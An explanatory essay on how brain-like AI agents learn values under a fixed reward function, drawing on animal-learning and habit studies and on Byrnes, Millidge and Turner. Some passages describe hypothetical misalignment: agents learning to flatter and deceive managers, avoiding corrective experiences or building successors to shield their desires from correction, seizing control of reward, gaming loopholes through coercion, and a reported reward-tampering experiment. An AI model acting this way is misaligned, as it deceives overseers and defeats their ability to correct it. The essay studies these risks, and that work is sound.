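Here r is the size of the outcome, each v is the prediction that one cue contributes, and α is the learning rate. Suppose r is 1. If the predictions from noise and light both start at 0 and the two cues always appear together, each prediction rises to 0.5, and the error disappears. If the prediction from noise has already reached 1, the error is 0 from the start, so the prediction from light stays at 0.

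Blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest. In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rats and mice that failed to produce it. So animals don't always follow the formula, and the first good predictor probably has an advantage over later ones without always blocking them.

### How a means becomes an end

When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he would take it out of his pocket to check Twitter. The thought "I'll take out my phone and check Twitter" appealed to him only because of its second half. Both halves were active whenever Twitter turned out to be fun, so credit assignment gradually gave some value to taking out the phone. After a while he was reaching into his pocket without knowing why.

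The psychologist Gordon Allport described the same pattern in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). His example was a man who goes to sea to earn a living and comes to love it. The man later becomes a rich banker and no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea, perhaps more than before. Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult motive back to a few instincts. He accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but thought they could continue after the earlier ones were gone.

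It is hard to prove that a motive has become fully independent. The banker may still get something from the sea that the innate circuits reward, such as fresh air or the respect of people who like his stories. Allport's theory also has to explain why most of the things a sailor does for wages, such as scrubbing decks, never become passions. Credit assignment partly explains this, because a concept gains value only if it is active when things go better than expected and no other concept has already received the credit.

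Moral motives could form in this way too. In an exchange with the AI researcher Beren Millidge in *All of beren's Comments + Replies*, Byrnes says his social drives and the situations he happened to be in taught him to value acting with integrity. He now feels some pull towards it even when he is sure nobody would catch him, though he admits the pull isn't always strong enough.

Byrnes doubts that brains mark the difference between means and ends. People like wearing a watch because it tells the time, and they like feeling good for its own sake, but he thinks the brain evaluates both thoughts by the same computation. As a hint, he mentions a survey by Spencer Greenberg in which some participants valued the existence of beautiful things as an end in itself, even if the things were deep underground where nobody would ever see them. Byrnes expects many people to answer such a question by saying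 that they have never thought about it and need a moment, which they wouldn't need if their brains kept a list of ends they could consult.

That is weak evidence, since the brain might have labels that people can't report. People can also usually say why they carry an umbrella, and they leave it at home when the sky clears. But that reason could come from the world model, without any label on the value. Experiments in which animals keep working for food they no longer want are a better test of what a stored value tracks.

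If learned values are not labeled as means or ends, an agent can keep valuing a means after the end it served is gone. Byrnes, for example, would not immediately stop reaching for his phone if he deleted Twitter. The agent's values would also be harder to inspect. Engineers who found that an agent placed a high value on charging its battery could not tell from that number whether it wanted to charge in order to help people or for its own sake. The difference might not show until helping people required the agent to let its battery run out.

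Byrnes suggests two ways to trace an AI's learned values to their sources. Engineers could attach a record to each valued concept of how it became valuable, with one link from an innate drive to "Twitter" and another from "Twitter" to "take out phone". He calls this brainstorming and doesn't know whether it could work. In his second, more developed suggestion, the agent would have a separate critic for each innate drive, so a thought valued at 0.7 might get 0.1 from curiosity and 0.6 from a drive for approval. Engineers could read these figures even if the thought were unintelligible and ten steps removed from any innate reward. They would learn which drive the thought served, but not what the agent intended to do.

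### Three ways a preference can change

An agent's preferences can change under a fixed reward function when it forms a new concept whose value isn't settled yet. For a year the newcomer has thought of the good buns as coming from "the bakery". Then a friend explains that this baker, unlike most, lets the dough rise overnight, and the newcomer forms the concept "slow-risen dough". Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the new concept gains no value from the next hundred buns, because "the bakery" already predicts them perfectly. If the newcomer had learned about the dough on the first morning, the two concepts would have shared the credit, and the newcomer would now have some reason to look for slow-risen bread in other towns. The newcomer's preferences therefore depend on the order in which they learned the concepts, even though the buns and the innate taste for them are the same.

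An old concept can also acquire new associations. Millidge's essay *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) treats concepts as points in a space where related ideas lie close together. A learned reward model gives similar values to nearby points, so value "bleeds" from one concept to its neighbors. If people constantly hear two ideas mentioned together, their points move closer together and the second idea takes on some of the value of the first. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way, and that the same mechanism explains why people who share one political opinion often share others that don't logically follow from it.

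A simple version makes the mechanism easier to see. Let the value of a concept be u · c, where c is its position and u is a fixed list of weights. Each time the newcomer hears concept y mentioned with concept x, y moves a small fraction β of the way towards x:

y ← y + β(x − y)

Multiplying by u gives the same rule for the values, so V(y) also moves a fraction β of the way towards V(x). Say the bakery's value is 0.8, the value of a local campaign against a bypass is 0, and β is 0.05. After 20 newspaper articles that mention both, the campaign's value is about 0.51. The newcomer has received no reward from the campaign, and the weights in u have stayed the same. Only the world model has changed, by correctly learning which things people mention together.

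Preferences change in a third way when the agent begins to credit a different concept for the same rewards. The agent from the previous section, which gets a reward of 1 whenever its manager smiles, might write honest reports for months. These reports also look honest, so the two concepts each get half the credit, 0.5. Then the agent makes a mistake that nobody notices, and the misleading report earns a smile. The agent predicted only 0.5, because only "looks honest" applied, so that concept gets all the credit for the unexpected reward. If the agent keeps writing both kinds of report and the manager smiles at all of them, "looks honest" will approach 1 and "honest" will approach 0.

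Byrnes thinks the agent might not even start with equal shares. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than "honesty", because how the agent comes across affects what the other person does next. He therefore doubts that engineers could let an agent learn real honesty and then freeze its values before it learned the imitation.

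### Innate drives or culture

Whether a fixed reward function would also preserve an agent's morality depends on where moral motives come from. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, attributes friendship, spite, norm-following and much else to a set of inborn social reactions.

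He thinks that most of the good comes from two rewards. The first, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the other person's feelings are about oneself. It makes people want their friends and idols to like them. It also generalizes to pride, so people can try to live up to the standards of someone who isn't there, such as Jesus or a cartoon character.

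Approval Reward doesn't specify what to be proud of, so people can learn this from those they admire. A child may memorize facts about Disney princesses because the cool older kids do. Byrnes also describes a route that starts from a person's own tastes. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other wine enthusiasts, and then takes pride in resembling them. Byrnes explains his own scrupulousness about honesty this way. He says he hates being confused, so he admires people who make things clear and therefore takes pride in doing it himself. He is unsure how some of the steps work.

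The commenter who challenged Byrnes's 2025 essay by citing the long acceptance of slavery gives innate drives a smaller role. In this view, culture draws on social instincts, but also on explicit reasoning and the fact that cooperation can benefit even selfish people. Reasoning can extend a vague instinct to people or animals it never covered. The commenter's example is utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Hardly anyone before the 18th century had moral feelings that matched it, but some people now have them strongly.

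Millidge proposes a mechanism for this but warns that many of its details are almost certainly wrong. A person who is hungry or cold gets clear reward signals, but one who is fed and warm gets few and still has to decide what to do. Such people fall back on asking what they should do, and their answer depends on what their culture has linked to the word "should". The cortex also sends signals to the areas that produce dopamine, so Millidge thinks it can partly reward itself for meeting standards learned from others. Writing as beren, Millidge adds that human values come from a long process of social construction, which innate drives influence but do not determine.

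Byrnes disagrees about the well-fed person, who he says still wants to impress friends, a reward he puts in the same category as food. He also thinks that people absorb culture because their drives make them want to, and that they copy the habits of people they look up to far more than those of others. He notes that some movements appeal to compassion, spite or curiosity, but nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves.

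The argument about leaves shows that culture can't easily make people care about just anything, but it doesn't show that innate drives determine what they do care about, and Byrnes doesn't claim that. Human genes have changed very little since the 18th century, while attitudes to slavery have changed enormously, so something other than the innate reward function must account for the change. Byrnes also points out that identical twins have very similar personalities even when raised by different families in the same country. But twin studies within one country can't measure the effect of anything the whole country shares. Byrnes expects that a twin of Nelson Mandela raised among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would have had quite different goals.

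Since Approval Reward can attach to almost anything that admired people admire, the two sides make similar predictions about humans. They differ more about whether culture could give moral motives to an agent with no social drives at all. The commenter thinks it might, and would rather the world be ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, than by a randomly selected human. Claude Opus learned its morals largely from text and has nothing like a hypothalamus. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, but he thinks this is because they were trained to imitate human writing. He doesn't expect a brain-like agent to learn by imitation in that sense. It would learn from text what people consider right, but it would need some reward to make it care.

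That answer is persuasive for an agent that starts from random settings and whose only source of motives is its reward function. It is less persuasive for the kind of agent Millidge expects, whose world model would include a language model from the beginning.

### Which morals a frozen reward function would keep

If Byrnes is right, freezing the innate part would preserve the source of an agent's moral motives, provided the designers had built in the right social drives. Without those drives, he thinks the agent would be indifferent to people by default, and no upbringing could make up for it. Even with the right drives, freezing Sympathy Reward wouldn't determine whose feelings the agent cares about, nor would freezing Approval Reward determine which virtues it takes pride in. Byrnes thinks engineers could at least choose whose approval the agent wants, by building in a detector for particular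 people. They would have much less control over what it learned to do to get that approval, and it might learn to deceive them.

If the commenter is right, most of an agent's morality would lie outside the frozen part. The agent could keep every innate drive and still come to accept slavery, if the people around it and the writers it read did. Anyone who wanted to prevent this would have to control what the agent read and whom it dealt with, or protect its learned values directly. If Millidge is also right that the cortex helps to produce its own rewards, freezing the innate circuits would not even hold the reward constant.

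The commenter doubts there is any general protection against truly unfamiliar situations except freezing an agent's values together with the concepts they depend on. An agent that learned its morals from the people around it and was frozen this way in 1750 would probably still see nothing wrong with slavery.

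## Habits that no longer depend on reward

A habit may need reward only to form, whereas reward keeps affecting the critic and learned preferences for as long as the agent learns. People sometimes keep doing something they once did for a reward long after the reward has stopped. Habits are therefore the learned component least connected to the innate reward function.

### Does the rat still want the food?

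A rat that presses a lever and eats the pellet seems to be pressing for the pellet, but it might press just because the lever is there. The outcome devaluation test can tell these apart:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers make the food unappealing. They let the rat eat its fill, or they give it lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that it comes to dislike the food.
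3. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses. No food comes out during this test.

The researchers withhold the food during the test so that the rat can't discover that pressing now produces something it dislikes. The rat then has a reason to press less only if it knows which food the lever produces and combines this knowledge with its new dislike.

In two experiments of this kind, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats that earned one food by pressing a lever and received another without pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less, which showed that they had been pressing to get it. A general loss of appetite could not explain the difference, because later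 tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, rats press less for a food they no longer want after moderate training, but keep pressing for it after extensive training. The newcomer walked to the closed bakery after a full breakfast for the same reason. Practice isn't the only factor, though, because rats that could choose between two responses while learning still adjusted to devaluation after extensive training.

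Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, looked for the brain region responsible for habits. They damaged the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, in some rats and gave others a sham operation. The rats then learned to press a lever for sucrose on an interval schedule, where a press earns sucrose only after some time has passed, which tends to produce habits. After sucrose was paired with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, both groups ate less of it, by similar amounts. But when they were given the lever again and pressing earned no sucrose, the sham-operated rats kept pressing, while the rats with damage pressed less. In a second experiment, damage to the neighboring dorsomedial striatum did not have this effect.

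The sham-operated rats disliked the sucrose as much as the others did, so the innate reaction to it had changed what they would eat but not what they did at the lever. The rats with damage evidently knew what the lever was for, and without a working habit system they acted on that knowledge. Because the damage came before the training, the experiment doesn't show whether removing the same region would abolish an existing habit.

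### An outdated value or a count of repetitions

Many researchers explain habits as stored values. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) describes this account, in which an agent uses past rewards to compute how good an action is in a given context and then acts on that number without considering its current needs. A simple version is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where Q is the stored value of pressing and r is the reward that follows a press. Suppose Q has reached 1 and the learning rate α is 0.1. A rat that becomes ill in another cage isn't pressing the lever at the time, so Q stays at 1 and the rat presses when it returns. If the lever then delivered the nasty food, with a reward of −1 each time, Q would drop below zero after seven presses. On this account, a habit is out of date, but reward can still correct it.

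Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that repetition alone strengthens a habit. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), they tested the idea in a computer simulation and not on animals. In its simplest form, the strength H of a habit changes like this each time the agent performs the action:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

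With α at 0.1 and H starting at 0, the first repetition raises H to 0.1, the second to 0.19, and the tenth to about 0.65. Because the equation contains no reward term, H would still rise to about 0.88 if the next ten presses all made the rat sick. The habit weakens only when the rat does something else in the same situation, which reduces H by a tenth of its value each time. If the rat groomed itself ten times instead of pressing, H would fall from 0.65 to about 0.23.

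The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues find it in William James's work of 1890 and point out that it conflicts with the usual view that habits are stored values. The devaluation test can't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict that a well-trained rat will keep pressing the lever when no food comes.

Recordings from mice provide more direct evidence for repetition. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on a sound's pitch. They measured dopamine in the tail (rear) of the striatum. The signal rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It shrank as the mouse's response to each sound became more predictable, and grew when an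 unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference. The signal therefore behaved like the term 1 − H, the gap between the action a mouse took and how strongly the situation predicted it.

The researchers then used light to release extra dopamine in this region while the mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice when they heard the same kind of sound. Releasing dopamine when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received the stimulation, so the extra dopamine doesn't seem to have worked as a reward.

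Reward still helped these habits begin. In a simulation, an agent that learned only from repetition never mastered the task, because it started by choosing left and right equally often and kept doing so. An agent that also learned from reward soon began to favor the correct side, and repetition then strengthened that choice. In line with the simulation, inactivating cells in the tail of the striatum in real mice had little effect early in training, but the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

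Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that a habit can therefore preserve a choice that used to be good without storing any value. If so, some of the lasting object values that Kim and Hikosaka found in the corresponding region in monkeys, the tail of the caudate, might instead be records of what the monkeys had repeatedly done. Monkeys can retain the object values for more than 100 days without reward.

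However, the mouse study didn't include a devaluation test, and the tail of the striatum is not the region that Yin and colleagues damaged. Greenstreet and colleagues did see responses to reward when they recorded from the rear of the dorsolateral striatum. Rats and mice may have both kinds of habit, in which case a frozen reward function would have some influence on only one of them.

### The dispute over habits in people

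In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that longer training has the same effect on people as on rats. Thirty-one people lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos when they saw certain patterns. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

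De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through longer training, and failed each time:

| What people did | Number of people | Shorter and longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Pressed keys to win pictures of coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue |
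| Repeated Tricomi's task in New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Repeated it in Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told participants they had done so. Responses to the cue for that wrist fell by 74% on average, while responses to the other cue hardly changed. The group that trained longer was not significantly worse at adjusting. People in all five experiments made some pointless responses, especially in the snack tasks, but more practice did not reliably increase their number. The training may have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, ranging from 18 to 254 days between people.

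Two other teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. But most of their participants barely adjusted to the devaluation, even after only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that further practice adds little.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) propose that some of these people still wanted the snack, since someone who is full can press for sweets to eat later. The researchers replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Training length again had no significant effect on how well their 107 participants adjusted. When they sorted people by how much they changed their behavior, 77% of the three-day group were in the more flexible cluster, compared with 56% of the one-day group, which is the opposite of what habit theory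 predicts. People in the less flexible cluster also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. The earlier teams' data showed a similar link between how much people still liked the snack and how much they pressed for it, so at least some of the apparent habits were probably choices.

The best recent evidence that practice produces habits comes from outside the laboratory. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) gave people a phone game in which they could search for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. Each visit cost a little gold. On the third day for one group, and on the tenth for two others, the game's warehouse filled up, so any more gold found that day was worthless. In their statistical model, visits fell by about 88% after short training, but by only 77% and 72% in the two long-training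 groups. A separate score of how well each person adapted did not differ between short and long training, so even this evidence depends on how one measures a habit.

Habits are easier to detect when people have little time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer fast but followed their goals when they had longer to prepare. The task in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced and revealed inflexible responses in one session of about an hour, but its designers had not yet compared it with other habit tests or with everyday habits.

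People can suppress a habit even when they have to respond quickly. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), Wagner, Frölich and colleagues had 60 people press keys within 600 milliseconds of seeing a target. In some blocks, the targets repeated a 12-step sequence. Occasionally two targets appeared, one with an 80% chance of a reward and the other with 20%. A model in which habits grew stronger with repetition fit people's choices better than one in which habit strength was constant. But people relied on the habit when it led to the better target and suppressed it when it led to the worse one.

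### A frozen reward function and an unfrozen habit

If a habit is a stored value, a fixed reward function can correct it after enough bad experiences. If repetition alone strengthens it, the reward function can affect it only by changing what the agent does. Some learned values adjust at once when the body's needs change, as when a rat suddenly runs short of salt, but nothing in H can adjust this way.

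Suppose the agent whose manager rewards it with smiles has written ten flattering reports, so that H for flattery is 0.65, and the manager then stops smiling at flattery. The frozen smile detector still works, and the critic learns from the missing smiles. If the agent stops to plan, it will write an honest report, which will weaken the habit a little. But if it is in a hurry, the request for a report may trigger flattery again, which strengthens the habit even though it earns no smile.

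Good habits can be lost just as easily. An agent might have a strong habit (H = 0.9) of asking its supervisor before it spends money. If it skips this step ten times during a busy month, H falls to about 0.31. A reward function that still strongly favors asking would give the planner a reason to start again, but it would not keep the habit from weakening.

How much this matters depends on how often the agent plans. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) found that people who tended to plan more also adjusted better to devaluation. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder do badly on such tests because their planning is impaired, not because their habits are unusually strong. Healthy people may have equally strong habits but override them. A brain-like agent that planned better than any human might therefore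 show few habits in a test that gave it time to think.

Even if it could plan, a brain-like agent would probably still have some habits, because planning takes time and computation that it could use for something else. It would make sense for the agent to plan unfamiliar or important decisions and handle routine ones by habit. This would cause trouble when a situation looked routine but wasn't, because the agent would have no obvious reason to start planning.

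AlphaZero has something similar to habits. Part of its network learns to suggest the moves its earlier searches chose, and the program searches again before it plays, so it can reject a bad suggestion. An agent that skipped the search to save time, and then learned from the resulting moves, would strengthen its own mistakes. Its designers could prevent this by letting it form habits only from actions it had planned. But these habits could still go out of date in any situation where the agent had stopped planning.

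## How far a fixed reward function corrects learned values

The best defense of freezing only the innate reward function is that the critic, preferences and habits will drift only temporarily, because new experiences keep correcting them towards the fixed reward function. Whether this is reassuring depends on how strong the correction is and what values it leads to.

### When a critic is sure to settle

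By the mid-1990s researchers had some proofs that temporal-difference learning settles on stable estimates, and also some examples in which the estimates grow without limit. As *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) recounts, much of the confusion ended with Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. They studied a linear critic, which describes each situation by a list of features and gives each feature a learned weight:

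V(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature of the situation s, such as whether the bakery is in sight, and each θ is a weight that the critic adjusts. Leaving out some technicalities, they proved that the weights converge from any starting point if three conditions hold:

- **Fixed features.** The list of features never changes, and no feature just repeats a combination of the others.
- **Fixed behavior.** The agent acts in the same way throughout, in a world that works in the same way throughout. It keeps returning to every situation, and it learns from each one as often as it actually meets it.
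- **Shrinking steps.** The learning rate falls over time, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this condition.

The proof depends on discounting. Suppose two critics each store a separate value estimate for every situation, and their different histories have left these estimates up to 1 apart. In a full round of updates, each new estimate is the immediate reward, which is the same for both critics, plus 0.9 times the old estimate of what comes next. The largest disagreement therefore falls to at most 0.9, and after 22 rounds it is below 0.1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that a similar argument works for a critic with only a few features, provided it learns from situations in proportion to how often they naturally occur.

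The final estimates may still be wrong, because a short list of features can't express every pattern of values. But the error is limited, and for the simplest version of the algorithm with a discount factor of 0.9, it is at most about 2.3 times the smallest error those features allow.

This is about the strongest support the defense could have. Under these conditions, an unlucky early experience or an odd order of lessons doesn't change the values the agent eventually learns.

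### How a lifelong learner breaks the conditions

In a brain-like agent, the critic's features would be concepts in the agent's world model, and the agent would keep forming new ones. When the newcomer learns about slow-risen dough, the critic gets a new feature, and the values it was settling towards may change. A critic built from a neural network also changes its features as it learns. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear critic whose estimates grow without limit, although they called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether this could happen with neural networks.

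The agent's behavior wouldn't stay fixed either, because its actions depend on its estimates and change with them. It also wouldn't keep returning to every situation, since some, such as its first week in the laboratory, happen only once.

Even the choice of which memories to learn from can cause trouble. Suppose the bakery has stopped selling anything, so that going there brings no reward at all, and the critic uses one weight θ for two situations. It values standing outside at θ and standing inside at 2θ. The correct θ is now 0. If θ starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the update for going from outside to inside is

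θ ← θ + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2θ − θ) = 1.08θ

If the newcomer keeps replaying the memory of walking in, but never the memory of finding the shelves empty and leaving, θ rises by 8% with each replay and is about 10 after 30 replays. Learning from the whole visit would fix this, because the step from inside back to outside multiplies θ by 0.78, so each complete visit lowers θ by about 16%. The reward function is the same in both cases. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that whenever an agent samples situations in proportions that differ from how often they naturally occur, there is some world and some set of features for which its estimates diverge.

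Shrinking steps are a poor choice for an agent in a changing world. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, an estimate is the average of all outcomes so far. If a manager smiles at 1,000 flattering reports and then stops, the estimate takes another 1,000 reports to fall by half. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 it takes seven, but the estimate never settles because every chance good or bad outcome moves it.

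Game-playing programs routinely break all three conditions and still learn to play well, so breaking them doesn't necessarily make an agent's values diverge. But if a lifelong learner breaks them, its designer can't use the theorem to guarantee that the fixed reward function will correct its values. The theorem also covers only the critic, so it doesn't apply to a habit that grows by repetition alone.

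### The salt experiment

Some learned values change much faster than one would expect from the theorem. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats to associate a metal lever and a sound with having water about three times as salty as the sea squirted into their mouths. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

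The researchers then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They had not tasted the salt water since the injections, so they couldn't have learned that it would now be pleasant. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever or the useless one, so the injections had not simply made them more eager to approach things.

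Later that day the rats did taste the salt water again and liked it. But when the researchers tested them five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the lever had lost much of its appeal. If the rats had been relying on how the salt water last tasted, the lever should still have attracted them.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered which taste the lever predicted and recalculated that taste's value from the current state of their bodies. Byrnes similarly argues in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that the learned predictor forecasts salt whether or not the body is short of sodium, but that the innate circuits respond differently to the forecast during a shortage. A fixed rule can therefore reverse an animal's reaction to a cue before the critic learns anything new.

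This effect is limited, though. Byrnes contrasts it with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats preferred the lever only if they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Otherwise, they pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain, even though only the lever had provided a drink.

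A related study suggests why. Rats had to press a lever and then open a flap to reach food. Those that had learned to do this when very hungry still pressed the lever eagerly when they were full, but didn't bother to open the flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of specific bodily events, such as a salty taste, fade within seconds or after a few steps, while the general sense that a plan is good can spread much further back. The salt water arrived just as the lever withdrew, so the prediction was still strong.

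Timing may not be the only cause, because the food behind the flap might also have given off a smell. Robinson and Berridge cite some experiments in which rats short of sodium immediately pressed a lever they associated with salt, and others in which rats had to taste the salt again before they would work for it. But if Byrnes is right, the instant correction is weakest for long plans, the kind people would most want a brain-like agent to carry out.

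### Changing the weights of the drives

An engineer could give an AI a longer reach than a rat has. If the AI had the separate critics that Byrnes suggested for tracing its values, a simple, readable rule could combine them, such as

V(plan) = w₁V₁(plan) + w₂V₂(plan) + …

where V₁ might be the reward the plan will bring from curiosity, V₂ the reward from helping the supervisor, and each w the weight of that drive. Changing a weight changes the value of every plan at once, including plans that will take years. Byrnes calls this "real-time steering".

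Suppose the agent is choosing between chasing an odd result, which scores 0.8 for curiosity and 0.1 for helping, and finishing a report, which scores 0.1 and 0.6. With both weights at 1, the odd result wins by 0.9 to 0.7. If the engineers halve the weight of curiosity, the report wins by 0.65 to 0.5, and the agent changes its choice without any new experience. A simpler game-playing agent that stores one number for each action would have to relearn those numbers gradually.

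This works because value is a sum of discounted rewards, so doubling one drive's reward doubles that drive's contribution to the value. The doubling is exact only while the agent's behavior stays the same. Once the new weights change its behavior, each separate critic has to learn what the new behavior leads to.

Real-time steering also can't change which of two plans the agent prefers when both serve the same drive. Flattery and honest reports both earn smiles, and the agent values them at 0.882 and 0.81 respectively. Halving the weight of smiles lowers these values to 0.441 and 0.405, so the agent still prefers flattery. The engineers would have to add a drive that responds differently to flattery and honest reports, which requires knowing about the problem and being able to detect it.

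Steering also conflicts somewhat with freezing. If the engineers can change the weights whenever they like, the reward function isn't frozen. If they write a fixed rule for the weights, as evolution seems to have done for salt, they have to anticipate the situations in which the agent will need correcting. Byrnes compares the weights to a car's steering wheel and thinks having one will be very important. He also admits that seeing what the agent is trying to do would be much harder than seeing the road while driving.

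### What the agent never tries

A reward can correct an estimate only if the agent receives that reward. Suppose the agent wrongly values honest reports at 0.3 and flattery, correctly for its present manager, at 0.45. It will always choose flattery, so it will never discover that honest reports are worth 0.81. The smile detector would score an honest report correctly, but the agent never makes one. Designers usually deal with this by making the agent explore, for example by choosing at random one time in a hundred. This does little harm when the agent is choosing between reports, but it is dangerous when a single bad choice can cause serious damage.

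Missing an experience can also be good. Byrnes has no interest in cocaine, although his innate reward function would presumably score it very highly. His lack of interest is an error by that function's standard, but he is better off not trying the drug and leaving the error uncorrected.

An agent that understands itself well enough can predict that some experience would change its desires, and avoid it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example of someone who avoids cigarettes because smoking might make him want to smoke. People sometimes go further, as when someone with an alcohol problem takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Here the learned values change what the innate circuits will reward, whereas the defense of a fixed reward function assumes that the circuits correct the values.

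An AI might have more direct ways to protect its desires than a person does, since changing software is much easier than brain surgery. It could lower its own learning rate, or build a successor that has the same desires and no way of updating them. Byrnes thinks that an agent with goals for the distant future would want to protect its desires by default. He imagines a man who is making steady progress on a years-long project to prevent nuclear war and is offered a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. The man would refuse, because he would drop the project if he were content.

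This default has exceptions. Many people are glad that their values changed as they grew older, though Byrnes notes that a cynic would call this rationalization. An agent could also have desires about how it changes, and welcome some kinds of correction. But a fixed reward function can correct an agent's values only if the agent keeps having the experiences that would correct them, and a more capable agent is better at avoiding those experiences. Avoiding them would protect good and bad values equally.

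### Whether the agent wants the reward

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained with reward does not necessarily seek reward. When a robot gets a reward for putting trash away, the reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The trained robot may care about trash, but nothing in this process has to make it care about the reward signal. It would then have no particular reason to seek out experiences in which the signal might correct its values.

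The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner has also become less confident that AIs won't aim at it, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that cares mainly about its reward signal, and points to an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged the model Claude towards tampering with its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

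Turner's argument seems mostly right for a brain-like agent of the kind Byrnes describes. Such an agent chooses plans using its learned predictors, not by calculating its future reward. Those predictors can stay mistaken even when the agent's world model includes the fact that they are mistaken, as Byrnes's own world model does about cocaine. The agent could still come to want reward if it had a concept of reward and credit assignment gave that concept a high value, which is roughly how Byrnes explains people's desire to feel good.

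Relying on a fixed reward function to correct learned values is a problem whether or not the agent cares about reward. If it doesn't care, it has no motive to let its values be corrected. If it does, it would accept correction, but it would want even more to control the reward signal and anyone who might take that control away.

### Where the correction leads

When a fixed reward function corrects learned values, it moves them toward what it rewards, which isn't the same as what the designers wanted. The agent with the smile detector wrote honest reports only while its critic undervalued flattery, and each smile that corrected this error brought the agent closer to flattering its manager all the time.

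Byrnes thinks this is a general problem. As an agent learns, its world model gets better at predicting the world and its critic gets better at predicting reward. Both improvements help the agent find and use any loopholes in the reward function. If the function rewards positive feedback from people, the most rewarding plan may eventually be to force them to give it, for example by kidnapping their families. Byrnes invites readers to write code for a reward function that would make an AI support human well-being, and promises to explain how an AI could game it.

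This argument assumes that the reward function has serious loopholes and that the agent can find them before anyone closes them. The second assumption may be false for a small warehouse robot, but both seem likely for an agent that invents its own strategies, since nobody has yet written a reward function that captures human well-being.

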